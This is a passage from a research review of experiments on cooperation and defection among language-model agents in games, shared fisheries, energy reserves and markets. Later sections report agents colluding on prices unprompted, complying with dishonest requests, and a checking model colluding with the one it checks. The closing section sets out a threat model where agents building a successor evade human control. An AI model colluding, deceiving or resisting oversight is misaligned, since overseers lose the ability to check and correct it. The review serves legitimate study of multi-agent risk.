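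Zhu and colleagues criticize Vallinder and Hughes's original experiment for using a game of limited length, in which selfish agents have no reason to give. But Vallinder and Hughes did not tell their agents how long the game would last, so the agents could not use backward induction, which weakens the objection somewhat.

Gossip made a large difference to newer models within a single game. But the study had no generations, so it didn't test whether their cooperation would last through repeated selection and rewriting.

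### Is reputation the best way to support cooperation?

*CoopEval* compares reputation with three other cooperation mechanisms, which are rules added to a game that can make cooperation more rewarding. Six models played four social dilemmas in every combination of opponents, making more than 50,000 decisions in total. The six included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each model was prompted to maximize its own points. In single-round games without a mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected, while GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four dilemmas.

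Under repetition, the same players keep meeting. Under reputation, players change partners each round but can see a new partner's record. The other two mechanisms rely on outside enforcement. In mediation, the models vote on a mediator's published plan, and each then decides whether to let the mediator act for it. If the mediator cooperates only when everyone delegates and defects otherwise, a player can delegate without risk of exploitation.

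With contracts, the models agree to transfer points depending on what each player does. In the benchmark's Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. Suppose a contract makes a lone defector give its partner 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0, so cooperation becomes the better choice whatever the other player does.

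The researchers put average payoffs on a scale from 0 percent, where everyone defects, to 100 percent, where everyone cooperates:

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection for higher payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the records of the partner's past partners | 23% | Not run |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | Not run |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
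| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

For the last column, the researchers started with equal shares of the six models and let those with higher payoffs become more common over 1,000 simulated steps. Without a mechanism, this selection drove out the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it brought payoffs close to those of full cooperation. GPT-4o's share also fell in these cases, partly because it sometimes randomized its choices to stay unpredictable. Selection can therefore remove or strengthen cooperation, depending on which behavior the rules reward.

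*CoopEval* does not directly retest the donor game, because its selection changes how common six fixed models are, whereas newcomers in the donor game read successful strategies and write new ones. *CoopEval* also did not run selection under reputation, the only mechanism in the basic donor game, because partners change, so there is no separate payoff for each combination of models.

The weak results for reputation are a reason for caution about the donor game, even though they were obtained without selection. Models defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet, which is the reverse of what indirect reciprocity requires. The mix of models may have contributed, since a few defectors can spoil the records of everyone they meet. Each group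 in the donor game contained only one model, which may have made a shared norm easier to reach.

The two studies' results also seem to conflict on whether more history helps. Claude and Gemini did better in the donor game with a longer chain of dealings, but in *CoopEval* the extra records lowered payoffs from 32 to 23 percent, a gap smaller than the uncertainty around either figure. In a separate test on the Prisoner's Dilemma, the extra records slightly raised payoffs when the history covered two rounds and slightly lowered them when it covered three or four.

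The studies also varied the history shown to models in different ways. The shortest history in the donor game was a single gift, while models in *CoopEval* always saw several rounds of their partner's own record. Going from one fact to three may help even if a much longer record confuses the models. Testing both kinds of history in the same game with the same models could settle the question.

### When copying success spreads selfishness

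In the donor game, other agents can refuse to help a selfish one. But in a shared fishery, an agent that overfishes may look successful until the stock runs out, so copying the most successful agents could spread overfishing. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues tested this with a fishing game in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, presented in 2026. Their agents had to learn from experience how harvests affected later stocks. In some groups, agents could see how well other members were doing and learn from them. In others, they could vote on a shared fishing norm, and in the rest they could do both or neither.

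The researchers ran this comparison with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B for up to 50 rounds. Groups that could neither learn from each other nor vote lasted 16.2 rounds on average before the stock collapsed or an agent starved. Groups that could only learn from each other lasted 17.6 rounds, and groups that could only vote lasted 27.1. Voting-only groups whose members started with selfish norms lasted 38.2 rounds. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents without a shared norm may imitate short-term winners. Learning from others sometimes worked well in groups that started with altruistic norms, where the successful members they copied were less likely to be overfishing.

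The benefit of voting also depended on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds, about half the other two models' average of 32.3.

Cooperation may decline more in larger groups. Willis and Leibo (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to write selfish and group-minded strategies for three social dilemmas, including one with a common-pool resource. They turned the strategies into code and let agents copy the strategies with higher payoffs. In larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and everyone received low payoffs.

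Zúñiga Bolívar's similar experiment with two-player games had mostly favored cooperative strategies. Group size may explain the difference, because retaliation in a large group also hurts those who cooperated.

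## How much do these experiments say about failures among deployed agents?

A systemic failure is harm that arises from the interaction of many agents and not from a fault in any one of them. For example, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town and let its user choose later. Hardly anyone would notice if one assistant did this, but if thousands did, restaurants would turn customers away and then stand half empty, even though each assistant had served its own user well.

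The assistant example comes from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which sorts failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as in GovSim's collapses. In collusion, agents cooperate where they should compete, as when sellers keep prices high together.

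Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination by training one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars pull right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull left. Either rule works well when everyone follows it, but the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with two of 40 for copies without this training. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems improve. Conflict and collusion may get worse because they stem from the agents' incentives.

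A forecast of systemic failure based on a game assumes that deployed agents will face similar incentives and behave much as the agents in the game did. It also assumes that enough of them will interact for the damage to spread, and that no regulator, usage limit or other institution will stop it in time.

### Do deployed agents face the same incentives?

In many of the games, the prompt includes an instruction to earn as many points as possible. Adding one such sentence made three of the models in Pal and colleagues' study almost always defect. An assistant that books travel or edits code usually receives a task instead, with no payoff table and no mention of other people's agents.

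Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, measured how much a selfish instruction matters in a collective-risk dilemma. Six agents start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, they keep their remaining units. If it falls short, they all lose those units with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 units, which leaves each agent with 20. If nobody contributes, each ends with 40 × (1 − p) on average, so reaching the target benefits the group only when p is above one half. When p is zero, contributing only reduces what an agent keeps.

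The researchers ran 3,950 games with five models. The table shows how much each agent contributed on average when it played with copies of itself. In the last two columns, the prompt said that only the agent's own cash payoff mattered:

| Model | No risk, neutral prompt | No risk, selfish prompt | 90% risk, selfish prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.0 |
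| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

The selfish prompt stopped most of the pointless contributions by Claude and Gemini, but both still contributed a full share when the risk was high. A selfish instruction therefore need not make a group fail when avoiding the disaster is in each agent's own interest. It does more damage in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent always earns more by defecting.

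Some users will want their agents to act selfishly or dishonestly, and a model that cooperates by default may comply. Affonso cites experiments by Köbis and colleagues in which language-model agents went along with dishonest requests 79 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for human agents.

Agents can also ruin a shared resource while carrying out a fairly ordinary task. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a model each manage the electricity of one user with spare energy by day and a shortage at night. They prompted each agent to keep its own supply running and warned it that heavy use of a shared reserve could reduce what the group could draw later. They did not ask the agents to protect the reserve, and the agents could not communicate.

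The four users together needed 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a round from the reserve. When the reserve could regrow by at least that much, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all kept it healthy or very nearly so. When it could regrow by at most 9.17 kWh, the agents effectively emptied it within 24 rounds in 29 of 30 runs. They could have prevented this by switching off some of their flexible demand.

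Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely selfish users would preserve the reserve if each round counted 95 percent as much to them as the one before, but would drain it at 90 percent. Self-interest alone therefore does not explain the result. The models' behavior looked more like the 90 percent case, though the researchers caution that poor planning or a misunderstanding of regrowth could produce the same pattern. More reasoning effort greatly reduced the shortfall for Gemini but made no clear difference for GPT or Grok.

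The damage was also limited. An empty reserve was a real loss, but it did not cause a blackout, because the public grid supplied energy when the reserve could not. On average, the grid provided 17 to 40 kWh per run, depending on the model. That is about 2 to 4 percent of the 960 kWh that the four users needed at night, not counting any demand the agents switched off.

### Does play in games predict behavior elsewhere?

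Economists have long debated how well games predict what people do outside the laboratory. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) gives the example of a game in which one player decides how much money to give another. People are less generous when the rules also allow them to take money.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that experiments designed for people assume a subject with beliefs, desires and a lasting sense of self, which language-model agents don't obviously have. A cooperation rate might therefore describe an agent's response to one prompt rather than a stable trait.

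A model that cooperates with copies of itself may just be repeating a default that suits the game. Huynh and colleagues found evidence of this. When asked separately, three of their five models mostly identified which strategy paid more at a given risk, yet they contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk. The researchers also ran 1,000 games in which a model played with five scripted partners. The models made the most profitable choices in only 186 games, and in all of those the best choice happened to be the usual equal share.

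Measurement errors can also be mistaken for strategies. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) checked their own benchmark of 1,855 games against the raw transcripts. They found that a limit on answer length had caused some models to return nothing, and that the software had recorded a fixed move for each missing answer. The error invalidated the published profile of one model, Kimi K2, and affected all four types of game.

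Another correction reversed their finding about prompt wording in a bluffing game. Rewording the prompt left Claude Haiku's bluffing rate near 59 percent but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 8 percent to at least 65 percent. Pechon-Elkins and Chun do not claim that play in their games carries over to ordinary social interaction.

Errors like these are unlikely to explain results that several teams have reproduced, such as the early models' failures in GovSim. They are more likely to distort rankings of models, since a technical fault can affect one model and not another.

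*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) directly tests the link between behavior in games and performance on other tasks. The researchers had 41 open-weight models play six games and then work in teams on scientific data. In each of 17,388 simulations, four teams of two or three agents shared one computing budget and took turns analyzing a dataset and writing a report. They scored the reports from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

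The most consistent predictor was a game in which agents must draw on a shared pool to do good work, but drawing too much leaves too little for others. Models that drew one standard deviation more in the game scored 0.023 lower on accuracy, 0.162 lower on quality and 0.232 lower on completeness. These estimates adjust for model size and scores on three standard benchmarks.

Other results are harder to interpret. Models that took more in a common-pool resource game wrote less accurate reports that scored much higher on quality (+0.651). In a version where players could punish one another, models that took more wrote slightly more accurate reports that scored much lower on quality (−0.520). Kumar and colleagues suggest that the second version measures how models respond to the threat of punishment. But models that take a lot in one version probably do so in the other, and regression often gives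 large, opposite estimates when two predictors are strongly correlated. Each model also has only one score per game, so the evidence for prediction comes from 41 models, far fewer than the number of simulations.

Kumar and colleagues describe their findings as predictive associations, not proof of cause and effect, and one of their results supports that caution. Prompting agents to think about what others believe and want made them more cooperative in the games, but in the scientific work it improved only completeness. Making a model play more cooperatively may therefore do little for its teamwork. The teams also shared a goal, so the study is better evidence about miscoordination than about conflict between agents that serve different users.

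### More agents, mixed models and slow connections

Most of the experiments involve a handful of agents, while a popular online service may have to deal with thousands. The strategies that Willis and Leibo studied came from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, and their groups had up to 256 members. The table shows the total payoff after 512 simulated users had spent 2,000 rounds copying more successful ones, from 0 percent for the worst possible total to 100 percent for the best:

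| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Common-pool resource | 91% | 15% |

Larger groups did worse partly because each player had less incentive to contribute. In the public goods game, a player who contributes gives up 1 point and produces 2 points for the group to share. The contributor gets back 0.5 points in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Users of a busy online service face a similar incentive, since each suffers only a small part of the slowdown it causes.

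Even when all 64 members used strategies that Gemini had written to benefit the group, they reached only 50 percent in the common-pool resource game. The agents were anonymous, could not communicate and never revised their strategies. Willis and Leibo present the results as signs of risk rather than precise predictions.

A larger population of agents does not always favor selfishness. Huynh and colleagues kept groups at six agents and varied the size of the population they were drawn from. In a population of six, copying favored Qwen, which contributed least. In a population of 30, it favored Gemini at moderate and high risk, and Gemini contributed almost exactly its share. An agent that contributes less than the rest of its group always earns more than they do, but in a larger population it also competes with members of groups that reached the target. The number of agents that share the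 same stakes may matter more than the number deployed, although the two studies differ in too many ways to settle this.

Mixed groups can also fail, as they did in GovSim. Groups of six Gemini agents reached the target in every game. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one of the six with Qwen, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. It usually failed because Qwen contributed nothing in the last round. Gemini's groups aimed for exactly 120 units, so they had no margin if one agent fell short. Claude's groups contributed slightly more than needed, so they could make up for a shortfall.

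Real agents also respond at different speeds, whereas in most games play continues only after everyone has moved. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) let two agents switch between cooperating and defecting every second for a minute. Each switch took effect after a delay of 0 to 20 seconds. The researchers tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, with ten trials per delay, and told the agents only to maximize their own reward.

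Both models cooperated most with no delay. Cooperation fell substantially at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, then partly recovered at 15 and 20. A delay gives a defector time to profit before its partner can retaliate. In one trial, an agent took the lack of retaliation as a sign of patience and defected again. Nishimoto and colleagues think cooperation recovered because very long delays interrupt the cycle of exploitation and revenge.

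The game's short length may also have contributed. With a 20-second delay, retaliation takes effect at least 40 seconds after an agent decides to defect, which leaves little time for a cycle to develop. All the agents were also assigned the same highly agreeable personality, so the exact pattern may not apply to agents with other personalities. The drop in cooperation at moderate delays is more informative because it suggests that agents that cooperate in a turn-based test may stop cooperating when retaliation is slow.

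### When cooperation harms everyone else

Sellers in a market face a dilemma much like the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each can gain by undercutting the others, but all earn more if nobody does. Sellers cooperate by keeping prices high, which makes their customers pay more. A model that forgives defections and keeps cooperating to the last round could therefore be a good partner in a fishery but harm the public as a seller in a market.

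In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language-model agents set prices in simulated markets with few sellers. The agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without being told to collude. Seemingly harmless phrases in the prompt substantially changed how far prices rose, and concern about price wars was one of the causes. The researchers found similar results in auctions. A company could therefore unintentionally deploy a colluding agent, and an auditor who read the agent's instructions might see nothing wrong.

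Hammond and colleagues point out that some methods for keeping AI safe depend on AI systems not cooperating with each other. For example, having one model check another's work is worthless if the two collude. An agent that shares a resource fairly could get the same overall cooperation score as one that would also help fix prices or cover for another model.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

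Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that groups of advanced AI agents were still relatively rare, so there was little to observe. Their best-documented market case involves simpler software. Around 2017, many German gas stations adopted algorithms that adjusted prices using data such as competitors' prices and the weather, and profit margins rose by 28 percent in markets with two competitors. This suggests that pricing algorithms can weaken competition, but it is not evidence about language models.

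A second case looks more like the overuse of a shared resource, though neither case is a collapse of the kind seen in GovSim. Willis and Leibo cite reports that automated crawlers, competing to collect training data for language models, overwhelmed some small code-hosting websites and took them offline. Each crawler's operator gained by downloading more, while the overload harmed the site and its other users. But the reports do not show that a language model decided how much to download, and a website can come back online, whereas GovSim's lake could not recover.

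Institutions may explain part of the gap. Website operators can block crawlers or limit their requests, and competition authorities can investigate sellers. Many of the games leave out such protections, although contracts and mediation greatly improved cooperation in *CoopEval*. Hammond and colleagues note, however, that existing competition law may not cover algorithms that collude without an explicit agreement, and that the law on responsibility for an agent's actions is still underdeveloped.

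The most alarming version of the argument concerns AI systems that help build better AI systems. If many copies of a model worked together on its successor, selfish or rule-breaking behavior could pass from one version to the next and grow stronger. This might produce a system that pursued its own aims and evaded human control, and failures that are harmless in a fishing game could then threaten humanity's survival. Copies of a model do share the same weaknesses, and people may be unable to review everything that large numbers of agents do.

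But this argument needs more than the four assumptions above. The bad behavior must also survive training and testing and grow into resistance to human control. Much of the evidence from GovSim points to poor calculation, which a more capable successor might correct. The donor game comes closest to the feared feedback loop, but it changed only the agents' strategies, not the underlying model.
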